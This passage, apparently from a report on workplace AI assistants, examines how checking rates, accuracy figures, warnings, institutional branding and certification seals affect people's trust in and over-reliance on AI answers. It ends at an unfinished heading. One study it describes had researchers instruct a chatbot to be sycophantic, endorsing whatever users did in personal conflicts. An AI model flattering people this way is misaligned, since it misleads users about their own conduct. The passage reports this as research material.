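Suppose 5% of an assistant's answers are wrong, employees check 60% of its answers, and a check detects 80% of errors. Employees then catch 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of the errors, and the 52% they miss make up 2.6% of all answers. If they come to trust the assistant more and check only 30% of its answers, they catch 24% of the errors, and uncaught errors rise to 3.8% of all answers even though the assistant is as accurate as before. At a company whose staff ask a thousand questions a day, that is an increase from 26 uncaught errors a day to 38.

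| Situation | Error rate | Answers checked | Errors a check detects | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular checking | 5% | 60% | 80% | 2.6% |
| Checking halved | 5% | 30% | 80% | 3.8% |
| Better assistant, no checking | 2.5% | 0% | – | 2.5% |
| Every answer checked, but poorly | 5% | 100% | 35% | 3.3% |

Checking less isn't always a mistake. An assistant with half the original's error rate leaves slightly fewer uncaught errors with no checking at all than the original did with regular checking. Employees who check less because the assistant has improved may save a good deal of time at no loss to the company. But if they check less because it now carries the company's logo, more errors go uncaught, since the error rate hasn't changed.

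The last row of the table uses the rate at which Chanda's physicians kept a correct answer when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one. They had looked at every passage, so an employer would usually count all their answers as checked. Requiring employees to open the source would raise the share of answers checked, but it would help little if the source were an old draft of the contract that also contains the same sixty-day figure.

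The formula assumes that people choose which answers to check at random. If they can pick out the doubtful ones, they need fewer checks. For example, if employees check only 30% of answers but these contain 60% of the errors, the uncaught errors are again 2.6%. Omission errors are harder to spot, because a clause missing from a summary gives the reader nothing to be suspicious of. She can find it only by reading the contract, which she was using the summary to avoid.

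### Accuracy figures

If people rely on a system because they overestimate its accuracy, an obvious remedy is to tell them how accurate it is. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. Participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI adviser's guess and could switch to it. The adviser was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers told only some participants how accurate the adviser was.

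Participants who did not know that the worst adviser was right only 20% of the time did worse than they had on their own. Those who knew its accuracy relied on it less and avoided the drop. The best adviser helped people about equally whether or not they knew its accuracy. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the undue reliance to participants expecting more of AI than the poor advisers could deliver.

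This is relevant to trust transfer because a familiar program or an employer's approval might raise such expectations, but Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test what had raised them. Disclosing an adviser's accuracy is also unusually likely to help when the adviser does worse than chance. If a workplace assistant is usually right, an overall accuracy figure would not show the employee which answers to check.

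In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average assessment of three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

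Qazi and colleagues did not test the benchmark figure and the case-by-case rating separately. The rating seems the more likely cause, because the benchmark figure was the same for all six cases and couldn't help a physician find the three bad recommendations. The rating was, in effect, a second opinion from other models. If those models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light might be green for a wrong diagnosis, and the physician would have one more automated cue to over-rely on.

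### Deciding first and slowing down

Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they can notice a disagreement instead of just accepting the AI's answer. But everyone in the CORA and *Adjust for Trust* experiments decided first, and many still gave up correct answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice at the start, so we don't know how much worse such a group would have done.

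*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. In the purchasing department, deciding before consulting the assistant would often remove the reason to use it, because an employee who has already read the termination clause has little need to ask about it.

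Srinivasan and Thomason tested lighter interventions. When a participant's trust was above 8 out of 10, the AI also gave a reason why its recommendation might be wrong. When trust was below 5, it gave a reason why the recommendation might be right. They tested both kinds of explanation on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B. Over-reliance at high trust fell from 56% to 42%, and participants with low trust rejected correct answers 44% of the time, down from 65%. A forced ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced over-reliance at high trust.

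Counter-arguments generally helped less when they accompanied every recommendation than when they accompanied only some. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting participants did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none. People may stop reading an objection that appears every time, and the same could happen with the approval prompts that coding agents show before they act. Software seldom has a measure of its user's trust. In the experiments, participants rated their trust after every problem, and the researchers' attempts to estimate it from behaviour alone were only moderately accurate. Participants also learned the right answer each time, which rarely happens in office work.

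More explanation doesn't reliably help people decide when to follow an AI's advice. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that one made it worse and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, so there is less evidence about what helps professionals.

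### Warnings

A warning is the easiest remedy to add, and many products already carry one. Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings on 2,610 people who discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, meaning it treated whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. In a banner above the conversation, some participants read only that the chatbot was an AI. Others read that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a third group also read that this could harm their relationships and well-being. A control group saw no banner.

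The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but they did not reliably change how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict.

The changes in trust were small, so the contrast between trust and influence is limited. The explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09, but the researchers could not distinguish these reductions from zero. The confidence intervals for these reductions extend to 0.19 and 0.20, past the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so a modest benefit is still possible. For willingness to repair the conflict, the result for the strongest warning does rule out a benefit of that size.

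Flattery also differs from factual error in that a person can check a notice period against the contract, but no document settles whether she was right to shout at her brother. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, may be similarly weak, but they did not test this. Until someone does, an employer shouldn't assume that a line saying "AI can make mistakes" will increase checking, or treat a fall in trust ratings as evidence that people are checking more.

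### When people reject good advice

Some of the same experiments that show automation bias also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. Srinivasan and Thomason's doctors rejected good advice at a higher rate, even when their trust was not low, than they accepted bad advice when their trust was high. Each rate counts only the cases where that mistake was possible. When CORA was right but none of its citations seemed to support its answer, Chanda's physicians corrected their own wrong answer only 34% of the time.

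Aversion is more likely when people have seen the system fail or can't see what its answer is based on. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants received frequent feedback, so they could lose trust after a visible mistake. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) found that physicians' scepticism about language models often arose because they saw no process for gathering evidence. Automation bias is more likely when errors go unnoticed, other work competes for people's attention, or the answer comes with a plausible source. All three conditions are often present when people use a workplace assistant.

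The two tendencies can also operate at different stages, with people reluctant to consult a machine but then accepting its answer. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), who offered participants a lie-detection algorithm that was right 67% of the time, without telling them its accuracy. Only a minority chose to use it, even though it cost little or nothing, but those who did almost always followed its prediction.

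An assistant built into the mail program weakens the first of those barriers, because the employer provides it and the employee doesn't have to seek it out. She may even see a summary she never asked for. If people who would have avoided a separate chatbot then treat the built-in assistant's answers as von Schenk's participants did, infrastructure could increase over-reliance without raising anyone's trust in the model.

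## A university's branded chatbot compared with ChatGPT

Most experiments on wrong advice change the answers and keep the surroundings the same. A German university came close to the reverse in 2025, when its students and staff could use the same language model through either ChatGPT or a chatbot with the university's name on it. Hannig and colleagues surveyed people about both. The final version of their study, published at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, is the closest thing to a field test of whether an institution's name changes trust in a model.

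### Two versions of GPT-4o

The university launched its chatbot at the end of 2024, and 5,593 people were using it by the time the survey closed. By default the chatbot sent questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Microsoft ran in a Swedish data centre, though users could switch to other models. The university had not trained or fine-tuned any of the models. It built the interface, a page in its own colours with its name at the top and a meter for the monthly allowance. It also set the temperature to 0 and gave every model the same instruction to be a helpful assistant. Only people on the university's network could reach the chatbot.

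ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the same months, but it could search the web and accept files and voice, which the university's chatbot could not. It also displayed a permanent notice that it can make mistakes, while the university's chat window had no such warning.

Hannig and colleagues expected the university's branding to make people trust the chatbot more and watch less carefully for hallucinations. In support, they cite research in which the logos of reputable companies made mobile websites seem more credible, and a survey by Nordheim and colleagues (2019) in which customers' trust in a company's service chatbot depended on their trust in the company.

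The survey ran from 3 March to 12 May 2025 and drew 526 responses. Of the respondents, 116 used both systems at least once a month and answered the same questions about each. Another 70 regularly used only the university's chatbot, 217 used only ChatGPT, and 123 used neither. The table gives average ratings on a five-point scale.

| Rating | University's chatbot, people who used both | ChatGPT, people who used both | Effect size | University's chatbot, people who used only that | ChatGPT, people who used only that |
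|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 | 3.33 | 3.27 |
| Experienced hallucinations | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 | 3.40 | 3.75 |
| Privacy concern | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 | 2.47 | 3.17 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 | 4.29 | 4.10 |

The effect sizes are Cohen's d, here the average gap divided by the standard deviation of people's individual gaps. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. People who used both systems trusted the university's chatbot considerably more, said they had noticed fewer made-up facts in its answers, and worried much less about their privacy. The results were similar among the 68 people who had never switched away from GPT-4o, so the other available models don't explain the differences.

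The survey detected no difference in caution. The confidence interval for the effect runs from −0.06 to 0.30, so any drop of the kind Hannig and colleagues predicted is probably very small. However, their measure was poor. It combined three habits (deciding whether to use the chatbot based on how much accuracy mattered, checking answers elsewhere, and rewording prompts), and people who reported one did not reliably report the others. The scale's internal consistency was 0.40, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. People may also say they check more often than they do. The null result is therefore weak evidence about behaviour, but nothing in the survey suggests that the university's branding made people less careful.

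### Which system made more mistakes?

The extra trust would be a mistake if the university's chatbot were no more accurate than ChatGPT. Hannig and colleagues tested both systems on 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The university's chatbot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. They suggest that the university's chatbot may hallucinate more often, even though its users notice fewer hallucinations.

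Fifty questions are too few to support that. If the two systems had the same underlying error rate, the best estimate of it would be 44 errors in 100 answers, or 0.44. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.44 × 0.56 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.099

and the observed difference of 0.12 is about 1.2 standard errors (z ≈ 1.2, p ≈ 0.23). Two equally accurate systems would differ by at least this much nearly a quarter of the time. Since both systems answered the same questions, a paired test would be more suitable. An exact one would count the gap as significant only if there were no question at all that ChatGPT got wrong and the university's chatbot got right. To have a good chance of detecting a true 12-point difference with independent sets of questions, the researchers would have needed about 265 for each system.

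The university's chatbot did slightly better on the other benchmark, HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise hallucinated answers. It was right on 71.9% of 10,000 examples, and ChatGPT on 70.1%. With so many examples, the gap is probably not due to chance, but it is far too small for a user to notice, and recognising a false statement is a different skill from not making one. The benchmarks give little reason to think that either system was more accurate in ordinary use.

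People may have noticed fewer hallucinations in the university's chatbot because they were less alert, as Hannig and colleagues suggest, but they also used the two systems differently. On a six-point scale from private to work-related use, the university's chatbot averaged 5.48 and ChatGPT 3.32. About 67% used ChatGPT to search for information, compared with 53% for the university's chatbot, and searching for facts gives a model more chances to get one wrong. ChatGPT had also been available since late 2022, and the university's chatbot for only a few months. A lecturer who caught ChatGPT inventing a reference in 2023 could still report in 2025 that she had noticed it making things up.

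### Was it trust in the university?

Hannig and colleagues did not find a larger gap in trust between the university's chatbot and ChatGPT among people who trusted the university more, as would be expected if the chatbot inherited trust from the university. Each extra point of trust in the university went with 0.27 more points of trust in ChatGPT and 0.34 more in the university's chatbot. The difference of about 0.07 could easily be chance (p = 0.44). The university's logo can't explain why people who trusted the university also trusted ChatGPT. Hannig and colleagues suggest that some people are more trusting in general.

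This is evidence against a strong version of trust transfer, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. The data are compatible with a difference from about −0.10 to 0.23. For the gap between the chatbots to disappear among people who felt neutral about the university, the difference would have to be about 0.58, far outside that range. A difference of 0.18, which is within the range, would be enough for the gap to disappear only among people who distrusted the university completely. The survey could not test the weaker version properly because it had only 116 participants, most of whom trusted their university.

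Trust was also nearly equal between people who used only the university's chatbot, who gave it 3.33, and people who used only ChatGPT, who gave it 3.27. The confidence interval for that difference, roughly −0.15 to 0.27, excludes the half-point gap found among people who used both. If the university's logo raised everyone's trust by half a point, a similar gap should have appeared here too, unless the two groups differed in some way that hid the effect.

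The groups may well have differed, because nobody assigned people to a chatbot. Someone who uses only ChatGPT presumably finds it good enough, and someone who distrusts ChatGPT has a reason to try the university's alternative. The people who used both were mostly staff, whereas half of the sample were students. Hannig and colleagues also recruited partly through the university chatbot's landing page, where they were likely to reach people who liked it.

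Asking about both systems may also have widened the gap. People who used both rated their trust in the university's chatbot higher, and their trust in ChatGPT lower, than people who used only one. This resembles the contrast effect in the smart-home experiment, where reliable rooms seemed better beside a faulty one, though self-selection could produce the same pattern. Questions about the university's chatbot always came first, which could also have affected the ratings.

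### Some of the extra trust was deserved

The university kept chats out of model training and had the data processed inside the EU. Users of consumer chatbots had weaker protection. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) examined how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek handle conversations. According to IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, all five providers can let people read users' chats for purposes such as safety, quality and support. At at least two of them, one click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down can override a user's choice to keep that conversation out of training. People who worried less about the university's chatbot were therefore at least partly right, even if some of them relied only on the logo.

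This also matters for the trust ratings, which averaged four items covering overall trust, the provider's intentions, its integrity, and the system's ability. A careful user could rate the university higher for its intentions and handling of data, but its chatbot no higher for accuracy, and her average would still go up. Many users may have thought this way, since usefulness ratings were almost identical (4.01 for the university's chatbot and 3.98 for ChatGPT). Hannig and colleagues have published their data, so another researcher could compare the ability ratings alone, which would test trust transfer better than the combined score does.

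In a five-question test about the university's chatbot, 22% of the people who used both systems answered everything correctly and 15% got nothing right. The test included the false statement that the chatbot offered models trained by the university. But people's scores made no detectable difference to the gap in trust between the two systems, so the gap doesn't seem to come from people who mistook GPT-4o for the university's own model.

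### Michigan's users judged accuracy separately

American evidence suggests that people can approve of an institution's chatbot without thinking it more accurate than commercial ones. For *Privacy Perceptions in the Use of ChatGPT Across Different Contexts*, Yang, Wang and Schaub surveyed 260 students, staff and faculty at the University of Michigan, which has its own AI tools. Respondents rated the university's tools higher for ethical standards, transparency and data privacy, but preferred commercial tools for accuracy and efficiency. They were also more satisfied with paid products such as ChatGPT Plus and rated the performance of those products higher.

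Respondents gave the university credit for what universities are supposed to be good at, but did not extend that credit to the quality of the answers. This is the kind of functionally specific trust that Lee and See recommend. The university's name may still have raised perceived accuracy slightly, if the paid products were so much better that a small boost could not make up the difference. But if a respected institution's name were enough to make a model seem more accurate than its rivals, we might have expected to see that at Michigan.

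A branded chatbot can also reassure users itself. The University of Michigan's *U-M GPT System Prompts* publishes the standing instructions that the university's assistant, U-M GPT, receives before each conversation. They include an instruction to "Assure users that their data is private", in line with the university's privacy policies. The assurance may be true, but a user who asks the chatbot about privacy gets an answer that the university wrote in advance, and learns nothing that isn't already in the policies.

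The name U-M GPT stays the same when the model behind it changes, as in Microsoft's mail program. A version of the instructions from April 2026 lists GPT-4.1 as the model, while the University of Michigan's *Emerging Technology* page reports an upgrade to GPT-5.5. The same page says that in December 2025 the university approved U-M GPT for use with protected health information. The approval lets doctors at the university's hospital enter patients' details, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot's diagnoses are accurate.

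### Reputation and experience

Trust may also come from the maker's brand. For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026), who works at the company Profound, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Zou recruited them through the online panel Prolific and asked them to rank providers by trust. Zou concludes in the abstract that users' trust is "earned through use rather than reputation".

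The main evidence comes from comparing people who use a product with people who have only heard of it. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted platforms, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the shares were 54% of non-users and 78% of users. Experience seems to matter, and to matter more for a less famous product.

But Zou's figures also contain evidence that trust comes from reputation. Of the respondents who knew of ChatGPT but hadn't used it recently, 54% put it in their top three, and the equivalent figure for Gemini was 60%. Zou attributes this to the fame of OpenAI and Google. She concludes that trust is both earned through use and inherited from reputation, which fits the results better than her abstract does. We shouldn't make too much of these percentages, though, because respondents knew about six of the eight platforms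 on average, and someone who ranked six names at random would put any one of them in the top three half the time.

We also don't know whether use raised trust. People who already trust a product are more likely to start using it, and Zou says she can't separate the two effects with her survey. The German comparison has the same problem, because people in it also chose their own chatbots.

Microsoft's Copilot is a more useful comparison for employers. In Zou's survey, 20% of Copilot users had a plan that a workplace or school paid for and 8% paid for their own, compared with 7% and 25% of ChatGPT users. Copilot also runs largely on OpenAI's models. Of the 556 people who ranked both, 61% placed ChatGPT higher, which suggests that an employer's endorsement and a familiar office brand don't reliably raise trust.

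That is only a rough test, because the two products behave differently, many Copilot users don't get it from an employer, and people may resent software they didn't choose. Still, the result is the opposite of the German one, since both products use models from the same company and the one with the institution's backing is trusted less.

An employer's name might even make people more worried about privacy. Zou had respondents choose between hypothetical subscriptions and estimated from their choices that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, but only $2.97 to keep the conversations out of training. She lists employers among the people users may imagine reading their chats. A company that promises not to train models on its staff's chats has addressed the smaller worry, but its logo could remind staff of the larger one. The German university's users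 did not react this way, but people may feel differently about a university than about a manager who decides their pay.

### How to test the logo on its own

The German university's chatbot had a logo, a login, stronger privacy terms and no warning, so even if the difference in trust were perfectly reliable, we could not tell which of these caused it. Hannig and colleagues call for experiments that vary such cues separately. The simplest design for this question would use one model and store its answers in advance, so that everybody reads the same text. The researchers would randomly assign participants to a page with the university's logo, ChatGPT's logo or an invented name. Within each group, they would also randomly decide who has to log in and who sees a warning, and keep the privacy terms the same for all.

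Participants might work through twenty questions about a topic such as examination rules. The chatbot would answer five of them incorrectly, and the official rules would be one click away. The researchers would record who opened the rules, who accepted the wrong answers and who accepted the right ones. They would ask about accuracy and privacy separately, and they would measure trust in the university some days earlier, before participants had seen the logo.

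If the logo led people to accept more wrong answers, particularly people who already trusted the university, that would be good evidence that their trust in the university had extended to the model's judgment. If the logo improved only the privacy ratings, people would be separating trust in the university from trust in the model's answers, as they seem to do in Michigan. And if people checked less only when the warning was missing, the university could add the warning and keep its branding, although warnings had little effect on people's judgments in the experiment on flattering chatbots.

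Researchers have already run similar experiments on other cues. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that people trusted chatbot answers more when they included citations. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports an experiment in which different groups saw different indicators of a chatbot's accuracy, on questions about medicine, mathematics and gardening. An experiment on university branding would also benefit from varying the stakes, since people who ignore a logo when they ask about a diagnosis might still be swayed by it when they ask about gardening.

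A study comparing a university's chatbot with ChatGPT would need to measure how much people rely on each one, as well as how much they trust it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used two interfaces for asking a language model about research papers, one of which matched the model's claims to evidence. They trusted the model less with that interface (d = 0.44), but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a change.

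If people accept a wrong answer 40% of the time under the invented name and 50% of the time under the university's logo, the researchers would need about 385 people per logo, or about 1,150 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes each person sees only one wrong answer. The total is about a fifth of the people who were using the German chatbot in May 2025. Showing each person five wrong answers would reduce the number needed, but not by a factor of five, because a person who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next.

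The university could also run part of the test on its live chatbot by hiding the logo from a random half of its users for a few weeks. It could not responsibly plant false answers there, so it would have to rely on the model's own mistakes and on whatever checking by users it could detect in its logs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation records show what users say next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions. The logs would show a student asking the chatbot for its source, for example, but not looking up the rule in the printed handbook.

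## Experiments that show users an AI certificate or seal

Besides showing who runs an AI system, as a university's logo on a chatbot does, a certificate or seal should show that an outsider has checked the system against a standard. Several groups of researchers have tested how people respond to AI systems with and without one. The seal raised trust in some experiments and made no difference in others. In the experiment most relevant to workplace assistants, a certificate affected trust before people used the system but much less afterward.

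### Labels that raised trust

Early evidence favoured labels. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed a census-matched sample of 302 people about AI used for three high-stakes purposes (diagnosing illness, approving loans and hiring staff) and three low-stakes ones (recommending music, planning routes and comparing prices). Each person considered AI with and without a certification label. The label raised their trust and their willingness to use AI in both groups, but more when the stakes were high.

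The label was a real one that a Swiss foundation had developed for digital services in general. Auditors check 35 criteria, of which 12 cover security, 8 data protection, 9 reliability and 6 fair treatment of users. As an example of reliability, Scharowski and colleagues give the requirement that the provider safeguard the continuity of the service. This requirement concerns availability rather than accuracy, so a diagnostic system could meet it by running every day of the year and still misdiagnose patients.

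Across the three studies in *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026), a simple "Trustworthy AI" label increased cognitive trust (the belief that a system is competent and reliable), affective trust (the feeling that it means well) and people's intention to use it. A label that listed the principles behind the certificate had a stronger effect. Much of the increase in intention to use the system seems to have come through cognitive trust, so participants apparently took the label as a sign of competence as well as good intentions. In the first study, only some of the 128 participants saw a label. This made it harder to guess what the researchers hoped to find than if everyone had judged AI both with and without one. The researchers recruited these participants through social media and direct messages, and about two-thirds lived in Germany.

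People who had seen a labelled system also had less cognitive trust in a competing unlabelled one. That may be unfair, since the maker of the unlabelled system might never have applied for a label. If an employer certifies one of its AI assistants, staff could also begin to doubt the others.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a label that could show a poor rating as well as a good one: a small traffic light whose colour indicated how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. A hundred people in Germany and Austria rated fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, to which Pfeuffer had assigned the colours at random. Trust and intention to use rose from red to yellow to green, and people rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones. Advertising slogans did not affect trust,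 and the label's colour did not affect participants' later ratings of the products' brands.

All three papers measured what people said about hypothetical products. They are good evidence that a label can improve a first impression, but they don't show whether anyone would check an answer less carefully because of the label.

### Seals that changed little

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found less support for seals. The seals generally did not affect trust, but trust in the AI system increased with trust in the institution that issued the seal. If the seal itself raised trust among people who trusted the issuer, this is a clear case of trust transfer. But some people may be more trusting of everything, as Hannig and colleagues suspected at the German university.

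*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a more detailed negative result from 520 people in Germany. Participants imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest as much of it as they liked. One group had an AI adviser called FinBot and no information about its quality. Another read that FinBot was certified by TÜV, an inspection organisation known in Germany for car safety checks. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot worked correctly. The rest had a certified human adviser.

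Proofs of this kind, known as formal verification, cover every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the cases somebody tries. A proof could establish, for example, that the software never recommends a risky portfolio to a customer who wants a safe one, but not that the portfolio will make money.

| Result | FinBot, no information | FinBot, certified | FinBot, formally verified | Human adviser |
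|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust in FinBot. Average trust was slightly lower with them, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, run from about −0.34 to 0.10 points for the effect of the proof and from about −0.31 to 0.11 for the certificate. A gain of much more than a tenth of a point is therefore unlikely. Compared with people who had no information, those who read about the proof felt they understood FinBot better, even though they had learned little about how it worked.

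The paper's title asks whether formal verification might still be "decisive for investment behavior", and Tausch and colleagues highlight the €15,000 gap between the medians. But neither of their statistical tests found a significant difference in the sums that people gave the three FinBots (p = 0.54 and 0.42). The verified FinBot received €4,346 more on average than the one without information, with a confidence interval from roughly −€3,300 to €11,900. The median is also unreliable here, because participants favoured round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices can change it a lot. An effect of several thousand euros remains possible, but the experiment doesn't establish one. The money was also imaginary, so even a clear difference would have shown only what people say they would do with €100,000.

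The certificate may have failed to raise trust because participants read that it covered standards and processes but did not ensure that FinBot "functions correctly". Seals on real products may come without such a caveat. But the participants who read about the proof were promised correct functioning, and they didn't trust FinBot more either, so the caveat can't be the whole explanation.

At the end, half the participants read that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and half read that it had lost 3% a year. Those who read about a gain trusted their adviser more by 1.25 standard deviations, even though the researchers had told them that market conditions were partly responsible. This single result, which could have been luck, affected trust much more than a proof that covered every input.

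### Before and after use

OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises a CHI 2026 paper of the same name. In the experiment, 644 people used an AI system online to identify bacterial infestation. The researchers varied whether the system had a certificate and whether it was reliable, and measured trust and vigilance before and after use. OwnYourAI is a consultancy, and its summary is more reliable on the direction of the effects than on their exact size.

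Before using the certified system, participants trusted it more and were less vigilant towards it. Hannig and colleagues expected a university's branding to produce the same combination but did not find it among regular users of the chatbot. Both results could be right if an official endorsement mainly affects people who have not yet used the system themselves.

After people had used the system, its reliability had the strongest influence on both their trust and their vigilance, and the certificate no longer directly affected either. The certificate still had an indirect effect, because a certified system that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

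OwnYourAI describes unreliable certified systems as losing trust "more severely", but people don't necessarily end up trusting them much less than unreliable systems without a certificate. Suppose trust in the certified system starts at 70 out of 100, trust in the uncertified one starts at 60, and both fall to 40 once people see the errors. The certified system has lost more trust only because it started higher. Any lasting penalty for the certificate could therefore be much smaller than the drop in trust. Tausch and colleagues looked for a similar backlash after failed investments and found no clear sign that certified or verified AI lost more trust. Their certificate had not raised trust to begin with, so people probably expected little more from the certified AI.

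Among people who used the unreliable system, those with a certified version also followed its correct advice more often. The measure was relative AI reliance, which researchers usually calculate as how often people switch to the AI's answer when their own first answer is wrong and the AI's is right. A possible explanation is that people who see a system make mistakes start to dismiss everything it produces, and a certificate makes them a little slower to do so.

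That is a benefit, but people also need to keep their own answer when the AI is wrong. A certificate that made them more willing to accept any advice, right or wrong, would also raise relative AI reliance. If a user disagrees with the AI in 100 yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 60 of them, and the certificate makes her ten percentage points more likely to accept its advice in each case, she gets six more cases right and four more wrong. If the AI is right in only 40 cases, those numbers are reversed. OwnYourAI reports that people with the certified version followed correct advice more often, but mentions no improvement in rejecting wrong advice, so we can't tell whether the certificate helped people distinguish right advice from wrong or only made them more willing to accept advice.

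### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single explanation is likely to account for all of them.

| Source | Participants | What the seal covered | What researchers measured | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | 302 | Security, data protection, reliability of the service, fair treatment | Trust, willingness to use | Increase |
| de Almeida and colleagues | 128 in the first of three studies | "Trustworthy AI" | Trust, intention to use | Increase |
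| Pfeuffer | 100 | Seven European criteria, at three levels | Trust, intention to use, value | Higher with a better level |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | An online sample | Several subjects, including formal verification | Trust | None in general, but an increase if people trusted the issuer |
| Tausch and colleagues | 520 | Standards and processes, or proof of correct functioning | Trust, imaginary investment | None detected |
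| OwnYourAI | 644 | AI certification | Trust, vigilance, reliance on advice | Increase before use, no direct effect after |

If Wischnewski and colleagues are right that seals help when people trust the institution behind them, the issuer is part of the explanation. But a well-known issuer isn't enough, because TÜV is a household name in Germany and adding its certificate to FinBot had no effect. Tausch and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted bodies such as TÜV. Comparing the certificate's effect on people who did and didn't trust them would help test whether trust in the issuer matters.

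A seal's effect could also depend on how trustworthy the system already seems. Tausch and colleagues cite Adam and colleagues (2020), who found that a website seal helped a site that seemed untrustworthy but added nothing once the site seemed trustworthy enough, a "trust tipping point." If this holds for AI, a certificate might do little to increase trust in the assistant in the purchasing department's mail program, because the employer's approval and ten years of familiarity have already raised trust past that point. An experiment there could find that the seal has no effect, but the employee might still trust the assistant more than she should.

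A seal probably influences people more when they have little other information. Pfeuffer's participants had only a picture, an invented brand, sometimes a slogan, and the traffic light. Tausch's participants answered FinBot's questions about their finances and read about the portfolio it proposed, so the certificate was one detail among many. They may have based their decision on the portfolio, or on what they thought of online banks. People using an office assistant have at least as much other information, so the weak effect in the FinBot experiment is a better guide to how a seal would affect them than Pfeuffer's strong one.

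It also matters when researchers measure trust, as the bacteria experiment shows most clearly. A study that ends before anyone has used the system will miss the later stage, when the certificate's direct effect disappears. The studies by Scharowski, de Almeida and Pfeuffer all concern the stage before use. Timing doesn't explain why FinBot's certificate failed, however, because Tausch and colleagues first measured trust before participants knew how their investment had done.

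### Users who rarely see an error

Participants in the bacteria experiment must have been able to tell the reliable system from the unreliable one, or its reliability could not have affected their trust. An employee with a workplace assistant often can't tell. Unless somebody else points out a mistake, she learns of one only when a wrong answer happens to be among those she checks and the check detects the error:

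errors noticed per answer = error rate × share of answers checked × share of errors a check detects

The assistant in the earlier example is wrong 5% of the time. If a check again detects 80% of errors, an employee who checks 60% of its answers will notice an error about once in 42 answers. If she checks 30%, she will notice one in about 83, and if she checks 5%, one in 500, which would take about two years at five questions a week.

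A certificate that makes a user less vigilant also delays the experience that would correct her first impression. The certificate's effect could last longest among the people who took it most seriously, because they check the system least. This could not happen to the same extent in the bacteria experiment, where everyone had to use the system and then rate it again.

A user's trust in a certified assistant may rise over time. After a hundred answers that she hasn't checked, the assistant will probably seem to have been right a hundred times. By then she might have forgotten about the certificate and believe she is relying on experience, but that experience would be misleading because it would include errors she hadn't noticed.

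When she learns of an error, perhaps because the supplier replies that the notice period is ninety days, she may be more disappointed than if the assistant had never had a certificate. She might then stop using it even for tasks it does well. An employer could reduce both risks by showing new users some of the assistant's real mistakes on the company's own contracts. The examples would also have to include correct answers in realistic proportions, or staff might conclude that the assistant is usually wrong.

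### What people think a certificate covers

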